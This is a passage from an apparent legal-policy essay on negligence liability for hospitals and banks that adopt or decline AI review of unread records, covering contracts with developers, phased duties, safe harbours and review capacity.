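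This arrangement lets the patient sue one solvent defendant without blaming a doctor. It also leaves the dispute about the software to the two organisations that signed the contract for it. But a trust normally breaches a non-delegable duty only if someone entrusted with the work was careless. If the developer had tested the tool properly and it still missed a tumour, the patient might receive no compensation. The contract may also exclude the trust's claim against the developer.

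Better contracts could reduce that second problem. Britain's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which reported in September, wants contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers to set out each side's responsibilities. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the aim is to avoid leaving frontline staff with "the full weight" of responsibility once the software is in use. According to its minutes, the National AI Commission's members considered unclear liability a significant obstacle to adoption.

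Individual employees should still answer for their own carelessness. A radiologist who has ten minutes to review a flagged film and dismisses it without looking is at fault. But if the hospital allows only ten seconds for the review, it is mainly to blame.

### Designing the duty

A regulator could phase in the duty by size and risk, as the American car safety rules did. In the earlier example, an institution needed about 14,000 files a year before AI review covered its fixed costs. The regulator might begin with institutions that have more than 100,000 unread records, then lower the threshold as suppliers offer cheap per-file review. Risk should count as well as size, because a small clinic's unread X-rays can matter more than a large retailer's unread receipts. Courts could make similar distinctions in cases that no regulation covers. *Varying the standard of care in negligence* defends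 varying the standard as a useful way for English judges to balance liability and non-liability.

The duty should also apply only to tools independently tested on similar records. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes the commission's proposal for staged authorisation, under which new models would work under close supervision until they had proved safe in practice. A hospital should not be negligent for declining a tool that is still at that stage. Registration is not enough, since HTN reports that many manufacturers place their own AI products in the lowest risk class. The commission also wants monitoring to continue throughout a product's life, so a duty to use a tool could end if its performance declined.

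An institution that tests AI review and decides against it deserves some protection. The legislature could give it a safe harbour if it records which tool it tested, on which files, how many errors and false flags the tool produced, and what follow-up would have cost. The protection should expire after a year or two, because prices and models change quickly and because Michigan's experience shows that protection with no expiry date can stay in force for a long time. It should cover only the decision not to adopt AI review, not carelessness in the checking the institution still does.

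The main danger is that consultants would sell every bank the same memo. A rebuttable presumption would be safer than complete immunity, because a claimant could overcome it by showing that the test was a sham. Texas has such a presumption for products that meet federal safety standards, and in *Toyota v. Reavis* (2021) the claimants overcame it.

The duty to review should grow with the institution's capacity to respond. Stanford Law School proposes asking which safeguards would grow in proportion if an institution used its AI a hundred times as much, and who would examine the extra decisions. A bank that doubled the number of payments it screened would have to show that its analysts could handle the additional alerts.

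Capacity has to mean what the institution could reasonably afford, not just the staff it has now. Otherwise it could escape the duty by refusing to hire. In the 95,000-file example, reading a flagged file costs far less than the loss it can be expected to prevent, so an institution that left such files unread for lack of staff would have to explain why it had not hired more readers.
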